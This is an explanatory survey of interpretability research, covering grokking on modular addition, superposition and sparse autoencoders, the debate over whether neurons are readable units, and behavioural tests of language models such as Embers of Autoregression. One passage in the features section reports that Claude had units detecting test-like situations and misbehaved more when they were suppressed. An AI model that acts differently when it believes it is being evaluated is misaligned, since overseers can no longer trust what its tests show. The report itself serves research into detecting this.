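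Any list of 113 numbers can be written as a sum of enough waves, so this description is informative only if a few waves suffice. A Fourier transform, which splits a list into its frequencies, showed that they do. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size in the network's initial number vectors, and later parts of the network used five of those six. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a single frequency. Five cosine scores explained 95% of the variance in the outputs.

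The researchers also found that removing any one of the five frequencies from the output clearly raised the loss. Removing everything except the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest of what the network computes mostly hurts its performance. When they removed the ten directions (a cosine and a sine for each frequency) through which the neurons affect the output, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers the same probability. By Harding's criteria, this is unusually thorough evidence of both information and use.

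Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues went back to copies of the network saved earlier in training and computed two losses for each. For the restricted loss, they kept only the five frequencies, to see how well the wave procedure worked alone. For the excluded loss, they removed those five and tested the network on its training sums, to see how much it still relied on memory. Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorised the training sums. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the loss on new sums stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss started to fall, so the wave procedure was gradually taking over even for sums already memorised. The sudden improvement on new sums came only after that, while weight decay was removing what was left of the memorised solution.

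These progress measures make the jump much less mysterious, but only in hindsight. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive such measures from the finished mechanism. At epoch 5,000, nobody would have known which frequencies to keep, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when a jump will happen.

### Networks that add differently

Other networks may solve the same task in other ways. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained many networks with p = 59 and named the procedure above the Clock. The Clock has to multiply cos(wa) by cos(wb), and a transformer can use attention for that. When Zhong and colleagues held attention constant, the network still arranged the numbers in circles, but it used a different procedure, which they call the Pizza. It takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points and works out which slice of the disc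 the midpoint is in. The score becomes

|cos(πk(a − b)/p)| · cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. With p = 7 and k = 1, the sums 3 + 6 and 4 + 5 both have the answer 2, and the Clock gives that answer a score of 1 in both cases. The Pizza gives it 0.90 for 4 + 5 but only 0.22 for 3 + 6, because the points for 3 and 6 are nearly opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. Networks compensate by using several circles. The Pizza network got 32.8% of all sums right with one circle and 91.4% with three.

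Both complete networks answer every sum correctly, so comparing their accuracy does not distinguish them. But the effect of a − b appears in how strongly a network favours the right answer, which can be measured from its output scores alone. A cognitive scientist could therefore have discovered the difference without access to the weights, much as psychologists use reaction times to distinguish two ways of solving a problem.

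Zhong and colleagues then varied how much of the normal attention they kept. With more attention, networks switched quite sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks needed more attention to switch. Many networks used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged the numbers in clean circles. The criterion was strict and many of these networks had weakened attention, so we can infer little about ordinary training from the percentages. But the results do show that we cannot analyse one network and assume the next works the same way.

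*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a common algorithm underlies such differences. This need not contradict Zhong and colleagues. The Clock and the Pizza both represent numbers as waves but combine them differently, and Marr's algorithmic level doesn't specify how detailed a description should be, so they could count as one algorithm or two.

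### Why training finds waves

A network could also solve the task by storing the whole table of answers, so a full explanation has to include why training leads to waves instead. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) still called it an open problem to explain the training process in as much detail as the procedure the trained network uses.

Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) had already explained part of the end point in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*. A network's margin is the smallest difference, across all the addition problems, between the score of the right answer and the highest score of a wrong one. Making all the weights larger can increase the margin, so they looked for the largest margin possible with weights of a fixed total size. An earlier theorem justifies this by showing that the network with the lowest loss approaches this largest margin as the penalty on large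 weights becomes very small.

In their network, which has one hidden layer, each neuron adds

(u(a) + v(b))² w(c)

to the score of c, where u, v and w are lists of weights. The square contains the product 2u(a)v(b), and the trigonometric formula needs products. Morwani and colleagues split the three lists into waves. They showed that, when the waves line up, a neuron's average contribution to the margin is proportional to

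Σ over frequencies of (amplitude in u) × (amplitude in v) × (amplitude in w)

This favours neurons that specialise. Suppose a neuron with all its weight in one frequency contributes 1. If it splits the same sum of squared weights equally between two frequencies, every amplitude shrinks by a factor of √2, each product drops to 0.35, and the two products add to only 0.71. Each neuron in any network with the largest margin therefore uses a single frequency.

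This is an impressive result, though Morwani and colleagues knew from Nanda's work what they had to derive. The theorem only partly fits Nanda's transformer. It requires all 56 frequencies to appear when p = 113, but the transformer uses five. The proof assumes squared activations and an unusual measure of the size of the weights. In experiments with a more standard activation and penalty, neurons typically had about 90% of their power in one frequency. The proof also assumes that the network trains on every sum, which leaves no new sums to test, so the theorem cannot explain grokking.

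Other theorists instead study how the network changes during training. In *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025), Daniel Kunin and others studied a similar network that starts with very small weights. Its loss falls in steps, as it does in the deep linear networks that Saxe and colleagues studied, and one more frequency appears at each step. In a demonstration with p = 20, they encoded the numbers with a signal made of three waves, with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5, and the network learned the strongest wave first.

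In Nanda's experiment all frequencies are equally strong, because each number is a separate symbol. A simple argument shows that the task cannot favour any of them. If every number is multiplied by 2 and replaced by its remainder after division by p, all the sums remain correct, but each frequency turns into a different one. For p = 7, for example, 3 + 6 = 2 becomes 6 + 5 = 4. A theory based only on the task therefore cannot predict the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, which must depend on the random starting weights and the choice of training sums.

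*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) derives equations for this competition in a two-layer network. Early in training, gradient descent pushes a neuron's output weights towards each frequency in proportion to the square of that frequency's amplitude in the input weights. A frequency that happens to start out twice as strong gets four times the push, which is why the paper's subtitle mentions a "lottery ticket". Such equations leave out smaller terms. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tested the effect of leaving them out in a network with squared activations and found that the second-order terms alone were enough for the network to generalise, although the approximation requires small starting weights.

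### Why the network generalises late

Vikrant Varma and others explained the delay in 2023 as a competition between two circuits. The memorising circuit forms quickly, but it needs larger weights to make equally confident predictions, so weight decay slowly shifts the network towards the general circuit. Memorising more examples requires larger weights, while the general circuit needs the same weights however many examples there are. Varma and others predicted that a network that had grokked would go back to memorising if its training continued on too few examples. Barez and colleagues report that experiments confirmed this "ungrokking".

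Many learning theorists would start instead from lazy training, in which a network predicts the answer to a new sum from training sums that its fixed kernel treats as similar. The numbers are separate symbols, so two sums are similar at the start only if they share a number. The sums most similar to 3 + 6 are ones like 3 + 5 and 4 + 6, and all of them except 6 + 3 have a different answer. A fixed kernel can therefore fit all the training sums and be useless for new ones.

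Tanishq Kumar and others proposed in 2023 that grokking is a move from lazy to rich training, in which the network first fits the data with the features it starts with and only later learns better ones. They produced grokking without weight decay, on a different task. Their account also fits a result by Ziming Liu and others, summarised by Barez and colleagues, that changing the size of the starting weights can cause or prevent grokking.

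In 2024 Neil Mallinar, Daniel Beaglehole and others produced grokking without a neural network. They fitted a kernel method to modular sums, measured how sensitive its output was to each direction in the input (the right-hand side of the neural feature ansatz), rescaled the inputs accordingly and repeated the process. The training error was zero in every round, because the kernel method fits its examples exactly. Yet after some rounds, accuracy on new sums rose quickly from near zero to 100%. This is strong evidence that grokking depends on learning features suited to the task and does not require gradient descent.

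Mean-field theory, which describes very wide networks in the rich regime, should then do better than fixed-kernel theory. In a 2026 online discussion, a researcher who works on mean-field theory reported that it recovers the right procedure for modular addition and that fixed-kernel theory does not. The researcher also claimed, more broadly, that mean-field theory can explain generalisation from a reasonable number of examples for any mechanism that fits in a small circuit. This broader claim rests on unpublished work, covers only Bayesian learners, and does not guarantee that a network will end up with the same mechanism.

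### Whether the explanations compete

Simon and colleagues see mechanistic interpretability as the biology that would complement their physics of deep learning. Modular addition shows how that could work. Nanda and colleagues described the mechanism first, which gave theorists something definite to derive. Without the theory, it would be hard to explain why single frequencies are better than mixtures, or why the particular five frequencies the network uses have no special significance. But the theorems would not have shown that Zhong's two networks combine their waves differently.

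Some findings also conflict. Nanda and colleagues conclude that weight decay drives the network towards the general solution, while Kumar and others got the same delay in generalisation without it. Late generalisation may have two causes, and a graph of training and test accuracy cannot show which one is responsible. The margin theorem alone does not explain the gap between five frequencies and 56, which may come from differences in architecture and training.

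Philosophers have used the case too. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents it as an example of studying how a network learns an algorithm as well as the algorithm itself. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and describes grokking as a transition "from rote memorization to principled understanding". The ablations support the claim that the network has a general procedure, but "understanding" seems generous for a network that can add only with p = 113 and cannot take another p as input. Any understanding would also have developed gradually, because the network partly memorised and partly calculated for thousands of epochs.

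Waves also appear in larger networks. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark reported in 2025 that three medium-sized language models represent numbers partly as points on circles and seem to add them with a version of the Clock. It is less clear whether researchers could explain other abilities of large models as completely. Nanda and colleagues write that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that their progress measures apply only to small networks on one task. The methods do extend to some related problems. Bilal Chughtai and others, in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), analysed networks that learn other group operations, such as combining two ways of shuffling a set of objects, and Morwani and colleagues proved a margin theorem for some of these. But mathematicians had worked out the symmetries of all these tasks long ago, so researchers could use them to decide which features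 to look for, and nobody has a similar guide for most of what a language model does.

### Where circuits come from

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to that weight's own effect on the loss, without reference to circuits, so it is a little odd that circuits result. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026), an online essay, tries to reconcile this way of training with the circuits it produces. It begins with "circuit Darwinism", the idea that circuits are units of selection that compete to survive training. Varma's explanation of grokking is roughly of this kind. CarolusRenniusVitellius came to think that this picture takes the hardest part for granted, which is what counts as a circuit and what as its environment, and that researchers first need a clearer idea of what computation in a network consists of.

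The essay offers two pictures of where circuits come from, "prune" and "precipitate". If pruning means that training removes everything except useful structure that was already there, and precipitation means that new structure forms, modular addition involves some of both. The winning frequencies probably had a head start in the random weights, but the match between a neuron's input and output waves developed during training.

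The essay also suggests working backwards by looking for parts of a network that training selects together. This is easy in Nanda's network, because most neurons each belong to a single frequency, with 44 belonging to frequency 14. The neurons of a language model don't fall into such clear groups, so researchers have to find the right parts before they can ask how training selected them.

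## Taking large models apart: features and neurons

Researchers knew from the symmetries of modular addition which features to look for. They have no such guide for a language model, so they need methods that find features without knowing them in advance. They must then intervene to show that the model uses these features, and they trust an intervention most when they predicted its result. For example, someone who believes that a direction represents the past tense should be able to predict how the model's output will change when they remove that direction.

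Simon and colleagues list four working assumptions behind this kind of research: linear representability, locality, sparsity and compositionality. The first, usually called the linear representation hypothesis, is that a network encodes a feature as a direction, and that the feature's strength is how far the activations extend along it. Researchers can then read the feature by taking the dot product of the activations and that direction, which means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. A feature whose values lie on a circle or a curve would count against this assumption, as would a feature that the network uses but no linear probe can find.

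Locality means that a small part of the network does a particular job, so a researcher can change that part and leave the rest alone. This assumption fails if an ability survives the removal of any small part, or if every removal that damages the ability also damages everything else. Sparsity means that only a few of the many features matter for any one input. It would be wrong if a faithful explanation of a single predicted word needed a large share of them. Compositionality means that networks build complicated behaviour from simpler pieces that keep their meaning when combined. Evidence against it would be descriptions that are each correct for one part but together give the wrong prediction for the whole.

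### Superposition

Neurons are the obvious place to start because they are actual parts of the network. In 2020 Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and others published *Zoom In*, a study of the image classifier InceptionV1. Many of its neurons responded to something recognisable, such as a curve, but one deep in the network responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and his colleagues called such neurons polysemantic. As Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* explains, a network with 1,000 neurons could have at most 1,000 concepts if each neuron had to stand for one. Nelson Elhage and others proposed in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) that networks exceed this limit because features can share neurons.

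The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. Give each feature a direction of length 1 in the plane, at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°:

(1, 0),  (−0.5, 0.87),  (−0.5, −0.87)

The dot product of any two of these directions is cos 120° = −0.5. If only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0), and their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The two values of −0.5 are interference, since those features are absent. A nonlinear step that turns negative numbers into zero removes the interference and leaves the correct values, 1, 0 and 0.

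The network's readings become inaccurate when features occur together. When the first two are present, their activations add up to (0.5, 0.87) and the network reads 0.5, 0.5 and 0, so both features appear at half strength. When all three are present, their directions cancel and all three readings are 0.

If each feature is present 1% of the time, independently of the others, this hardly matters, because 99% of the time that any feature is present, it is the only one. The average squared error, summed over the three features, is then about 0.00015. A network that gave each neuron its own feature and always treated the third feature as absent would have an error of 0.01, about 66 times as large. The advantage disappears only when each feature is present more than about 46% of the time, so superposition suits rare features but not common ones.

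In this example, the first neuron responds to all three features, but nothing about the features explains why. Rotating the triangle by 20° would work equally well and give both neurons different mixtures of features. If real networks are like this, looking for what a neuron's inputs have in common is pointless.

Spaces with more dimensions have room for many more nearly perpendicular directions. In 4,096 dimensions, two random unit vectors typically have a dot product of only about 0.016, positive or negative, so the space can hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two.

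### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers who accept this picture want to recover the features from the neurons that share them. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the activations of the first. In its basic form it computes

f = ReLU(Wₑx + bₑ)  and  x̂ = W_d f + b_d

Here x is a vector of activations from the model, ReLU is the step that turns negative numbers into zero, and f is a list of feature strengths, usually much longer than x. Each column of W_d is the direction of one feature, and x̂ is the autoencoder's attempt to rebuild x from those directions. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets b to reduce

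‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|

The first term is the error in rebuilding x. The second is a penalty for using features, scaled by λ. The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. The point (1, 0) is the first direction taken once, but it is also twice the first plus the second plus the third, because equal amounts of all three cancel. Both versions rebuild the point exactly, but the penalty is λ for the simple version and 4λ for the other, so training pushes toward the simple one.

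This penalty makes the autoencoder underestimate the strength of every feature it finds. For a single feature with true strength 1, the loss (1 − f)² + λf is lowest when the estimate f is 1 − λ/2. Some later versions avoid this by allowing a fixed number of active features instead of penalizing them. The researcher also has to choose how long the list of features is, and a longer list tends to split broad features into narrower ones, so the method cannot determine how many features a model has.

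In 2024 Anthropic trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on its model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers held it at a high value, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This is good evidence that the feature can affect the output in the expected way, but it does not establish that the full list of features contains the model's own units. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that autoencoders can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights.

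### Counting characters in Claude

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and others at Anthropic, gives one of the most complete accounts of a mechanism in a commercial model. It explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku breaks lines when continuing text that has a fixed maximum line width. The model must start a new line before the next word would exceed the limit, which is difficult because it receives text as tokens and its input doesn't include their widths.

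The model adds up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break and represents the total as a position on a curve that winds through a few dimensions of the residual stream. Attention then twists this curve so that the model can compare the current count with the line width and estimate how many characters are left. The model represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in perpendicular directions, so that a straight boundary separates words that fit from words that do not. Gurnee and others tested this account by intervening on the representations. They also found character sequences, which they compare to visual illusions, that disrupt the count and cause the model to misjudge the line.

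A curve is a sensible way to store a character count. On a straight line, 41 and 42 would be hard to tell apart unless the line were very long, and a separate direction for each number would not show that the two are close. Sparse features also appear in this analysis, each active over some range of counts, and together they cover the curve. But a researcher who had only the list of features would see separate detectors and could easily miss that they are neighbours on one curve.

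Other models also have features of more than one dimension. Joshua Engels and others reported in 2024 that several language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months in another. When they moved the activations around the circle, the models' answers to questions such as which day comes two days after Monday changed accordingly. The modular addition network had similar circles, but its task consists only of arithmetic on a circle. These results count against the strict form of linear representability, in which every feature is a single direction. They are compatible with a weaker form, since the circle for weekdays lies in a small flat part of the space that researchers can find and change.

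Other researchers have looked for features that matter more than line breaks. *Neurons for Desperation* reports that Anthropic's researchers found units in Claude that respond when a situation looks like a test, and that the model misbehaved more when they turned these units off. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary language rather than as a list of numbered features.

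### Cammarata's change of mind

In October 2026, Cammarata argued that he and his colleagues had misread the cat-and-car neuron, which he had helped discover. He now works at Goodfire, a start-up that sells interpretability tools. In his essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he rejects superposition as the explanation for the early examples. He argues that a network's own neurons are readable units, and that researchers do not need to untangle them with a second network first.

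On his new reading, the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. *推翻一切！* ("Overturning everything!", 2026), an article from the Chinese technology site Leiphone, reports that the neuron also fires for the pointed faces of foxes and V-shaped jets of water from fireboats, while round things such as balls and wheels have the opposite effect. These cases make the reading more than a redescription because they contain neither cats nor cars. Researchers used to find out what a neuron does by generating the image that excites it most. According to Leiphone, such images tended to pick up stray fur and whiskers because the training data contained so many animals.

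*Zoom In* had also described a circuit in which a car feature spread into a set of dog neurons. This was the original example of superposition, and later neurons were supposed to recover the car feature from that set. Cammarata now reports that nothing reads that combination of neurons. Leiphone explains that he thinks the neurons detect objects that face the camera symmetrically, as both dogs and cars often do in photographs. He adds that this was the only such circuit he ever saw, and that he knows of no other in print.

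The last layer of InceptionV1 had seemed hopeless to interpret because almost none of its neurons were interpretable on their own. Cammarata trained versions with later improvements to the architecture, keeping the size and the training data the same, and judged 99–100% of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret. This shows that a network of that size does not have to be hard to interpret, but the improved network differs from the one researchers had found unreadable. When he retrained the original design, its deep layers were still messy. He followed the least interpretable neurons he could find through training and concluded that they had grown too far into neighbouring territory.

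He calls this kind of growth recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model started by detecting "iy", extended to "diy" and ended up responding to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". But a chain of associations can connect almost any two things, so a person who sees only the finished neuron could invent one for a random mixture too. Watching the neuron during training is a much better test, because it shows whether each intermediate step occurred.

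Leiphone also describes an experiment in which Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network. If lack of space causes superposition, those ten neurons should have responded to mixtures of unrelated things. Instead they became broader. One neuron for curves and rings replaced ten detectors for curves at particular angles. However, the triangle calculation suggests that this is a rather weak test, because superposition only helps with features that are usually absent, and most photographs contain curves.

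Cammarata's best-known estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model. In models of this type, a neuron's activation is the product of a gate, which is close to zero unless its input is positive, and a second number, which can have either sign. A neuron can therefore fire positively or negatively, and Cammarata examines these two poles separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

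In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The two studies used different models and different standards, so their results don't show that the share has risen from 1.7% to 90%. The 2023 project gave a language model a written explanation of a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and asked it to predict how strongly the neuron would fire on each token. A neuron counted toward the 1.7% only if the predictions accounted for roughly half of the variation in its firing. A pole can have one main function and still fail that test if its description gives the right topic but doesn't predict how strongly the pole fires.

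Cammarata says his figure depends on where one sets the thresholds. He describes a neuron for the Titanic that also activates more weakly on voyages in general, steam engines and other technology of the period. One could count that as one job or several. Some activations that seemed unrelated came just before the word "boat", which his tool had missed because it looked only at the preceding text. For strong activations in small samples, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

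### Measuring what neurons do

Others had been moving back to neurons before the essay appeared. In January 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) showed that MLP neurons were as sparse a set of units as sparse autoencoder features. If neurons were arbitrary mixtures, one would expect autoencoders to do clearly better.

Goodfire published its technical case in November. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, named three ways neurons could have turned out to be bad units. Neurons might rarely have identifiable roles, they might fire strongly for too wide a range of things to describe briefly, or their firing might be impossible to predict from a description. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs called experts and a router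 sends each token to a few of them.

For each token, Tigges and colleagues set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced which earlier components drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped its firings by these connections. Most neurons had either a single group or one that mattered far more than the others. They concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

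They also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given a description, a judge model could tell text that makes the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, so this result is less impressive than it looks. A judge given the description "places in the western United States" would do well even on a neuron that responds only to Colorado. The accuracy is also less impressive for neurons that rarely fire. Suppose a neuron fires strongly in one passage out of 1,000, and the judge is right 95% of the time both when it fires and when it does not. Only about 2% of the passages the judge picks out would make the neuron fire.

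The simulation test is more demanding because the description has to be good enough to stand in for the neuron inside the working model. Removing a neuron damages the model's predictions. Tigges and colleagues replaced the neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description, token by token, and this repaired 73% of the damage that a perfect simulation could have repaired. They also wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of ten billion tokens, which would be difficult if they were wrong about what the neurons detect.

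inneratom-ai (2026) checked the 92.2% figure in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* and points out that Goodfire left one part of the model untouched, a shared expert that processes every token. With the shared expert included, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons instead of 7.8%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, keeping 12% is enough to stay within the same rise in loss.

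inneratom-ai then measured 23 open models with the same limit on the loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed for each token rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The sparsity assumption therefore looks better as a percentage than as a count. Even if all 286,000 neurons had perfect labels, nobody could read the list to find out why the model chose a word. Explanations of particular answers can be much shorter, as Arora and colleagues' circuits suggest, because most of what a model computes at a token has little to do with the question a researcher is asking.

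When a neuron fires, it adds its activation times a fixed vector to the residual stream, so researchers can study what that vector means separately from what made the neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases, the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". An automatic description of when the neuron fires did not mention the name.

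In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This is probably the best evidence against superposition in neurons. A neuron has only one output vector, so if it served two unrelated features, it would add something of both whenever either was present. The finding depends on the tool that translated the vectors into concepts, which would miss a second concept it could not express.

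### What the two views predict

Much of the evidence in this dispute fits either view. Under superposition, a neuron's weak activations could be mostly interference, so removing them might do little harm. A neuron that fires for several kinds of text is also no test, because everybody agrees that such neurons exist. The predictions differ in these cases:

| Test | Unrelated features share neurons | Neurons group related things |
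|---|---|---|
| Train a network with too few neurons for its rare features | Neurons take on unrelated jobs | Neurons take on broader jobs |
| Train again from new random weights | The mixtures change arbitrarily | The groups make sense each time |
| Examine the vector that a neuron adds | It often combines unrelated concepts | It usually has one theme |
| Look for later neurons that reassemble a scattered feature | They are common | They are rare or absent |
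| Compare circuits made of neurons and of autoencoder features | Feature circuits are much smaller | The sizes are similar |

Both views could also be right, about different parts of the network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects features to share dimensions in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 459,000 neurons (14,336 in each of 32 layers) write to a stream with only 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors could not all be at right angles even if every neuron had a single clear meaning. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere, including in the neurons, would cause too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile.

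If Linsefors is right, Cammarata's criticism applies more to autoencoders trained on neurons than to those trained on the residual stream. Researchers would still need a way to untangle the stream, or they would have to describe its contents entirely through the components that write to it and read from it. The curve for counting characters is awkward for the neuron view too, because it lies in the stream and no single neuron corresponds to it.

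### Reactions

The essay drew much attention, and one researcher called it a major moment in the history of science. MIT Technology Review also spoke to sceptics, and *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarises their objections. Chris Potts, of Stanford University, considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it made the underlying problems no easier. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition and is now at Google DeepMind, found the essay interesting but did not think it significantly changed the big picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports that Nanda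 also thought Cammarata used the word "readable" too loosely.

Potts's criticism was fair in October, when Cammarata himself called the essay a working hypothesis. Three weeks later, Tigges and colleagues published measurements that address part of the criticism, though they come from the same company and a single model. Cammarata replied to the sceptics that some readers had taken his claims too far, that he was not offering a full solution, and that he did not yet know how much combinations of neurons matter.

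Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% are compatible because they measure different things. Cammarata's figure is the share of neuron poles for which one can name a main function. Hilton's is presumably a rough guess at how much of the whole computation anyone can explain, including how the parts interact. The 459,000 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B form about a hundred billion pairs, and labeling each neuron does not show which pairs matter. Shone and Dunlap found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although the neurons involved generally represent related concepts. So facts in these models seem to be readable even though they are spread across many neurons.

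testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's work but returns to the original purpose of the field, which was to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody expected. For that purpose it matters which prompts the researchers test. A loss that rises by 2.9% on average could rise much more on the rare text where a model does something dangerous.

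Goodfire has a commercial interest in the claim that models are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This is a reason to give more weight to the studies by Arora and colleagues and by Shone and Dunlap, which support parts of the case from outside the company.

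Meanwhile, two of the largest groups in the field had become less ambitious. Nanda's team at DeepMind turned away from reverse-engineering whole models in 2025. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar move at Anthropic, from full decomposition towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. Neurons are useful for such work but not exceptional. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, without any extra training.

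## Behavioural experiments from cognitive science

Researchers who cannot inspect a model's internals, or who doubt what others have found there, can learn a lot from its answers. Psychologists have mostly had to work this way, and much of their skill is in choosing the questions. In *Counting on Thinking* (2026), for example, a language model receives a series of letters, one per turn, and has to say whether A or B is more common. The standard series has 40 letters, split 22 to 18. The experimenters then change one thing at a time: the length of the series, the size of the difference, or the share of irrelevant letters. If accuracy drops, they know which change was responsible. They couldn't learn this from a benchmark that reports the percentage of correct answers to thousands of unrelated questions.

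Researchers can usually learn more about how a system works from its errors than from its score. Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones, so two systems that get everything right may work in completely different ways, while an unusual pattern of mistakes has fewer possible explanations. They interpret the pattern by comparing it with people's answers to the same questions or with an ideal solution.

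### Rational analysis

Many cognitive scientists decide which questions to ask by using rational analysis, a method the psychologist John Anderson set out in 1990. They work out what problem a system has adapted to solve and predict its behaviour from that, before they know anything about its mechanism. Anderson described the problem by the system's goal, its environment and its computational limits. Biologists reason similarly. A bird called Clark's nutcracker buries thousands of seeds a year and has to find them months later, so biologists would expect it to have a good memory for places. It does better on tests of spatial memory than the scrub jay, a relative that depends much less on buried seeds.

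In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) applied this reasoning to language models. The goal is to predict the next word, the environment is internet text, and the limits are those of a transformer. They left out the later training on instructions and human ratings because it is much shorter. Their main prediction was that a model will do better when the right answer is likely text, even if the task is unrelated to likelihood.

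The argument rests on Bayes' rule. A system that picks the most probable output for a given input picks the one with the highest value of

P(input | output) × P(output)

The first term is how well the output accounts for the input, and the second is how common the output is as text. Take rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and a message whose last word is "bjy". The answer is "owl", since "own" would have been "bja". For a perfect decoder, the first term is zero for "own", so the word's frequency doesn't matter. But a network is rarely completely certain. Suppose its first term is 0.99 for "owl" and 0.01 for "own", and that "own" is a thousand times as likely in that sentence. Then the product of the two terms is about ten times as large for "own" as for "owl". McCoy and colleagues claim, at Marr's computational level, that a system with this goal should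 behave more or less as if it multiplied the two terms. They do not claim that a network actually does this multiplication.

### Embers of autoregression

McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, most of which a short program could solve. For several of them they used three sets of sentences. They took 100 ordinary sentences from a news site, replaced some of the words with unlikely ones of the same length, and then shuffled the result. "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and finally "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" In other tests they compared a common task with a rare one of about the same complexity. These are some of GPT-4's results:

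| Task | What varies | Likely or common | Unlikely or rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decode rot-13 | The answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | The answer | 97% | 53% |
| Decode Pig Latin | The answer | 83% | 28% |
| Decode a cipher | Shift of 3 or shift of 2 | 76% | 2% |
| Form an acronym | First or second letters | 76% | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical or reverse order | 80% | 32% |
| Calculate | (9/5)x + 32 or (7/5)x + 31 | 33% | 0% |

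In the most striking result, on ciphers, GPT-4 scored 82% when letters were shifted by one place, 76% by three and only 2% by two, although a person who can shift letters by one and by three can also shift them by two. GPT-4 scored at least 50% with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, and below 3% with all 22 others. Those three shifts are the most common in a large sample of web text. People use 1 to explain the idea, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. The match is imperfect, because 13 is by far the most common of the three but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that its training text may have differed from their sample.

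They also checked two other explanations. GPT-4 receives tokens instead of letters, which could have made any letter task hard, but it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly. Reverse order might also be harder than forward order in general, but GPT-4 sorted numbers almost equally well in ascending and descending order (82% and 80%), which web text mentions about equally often.

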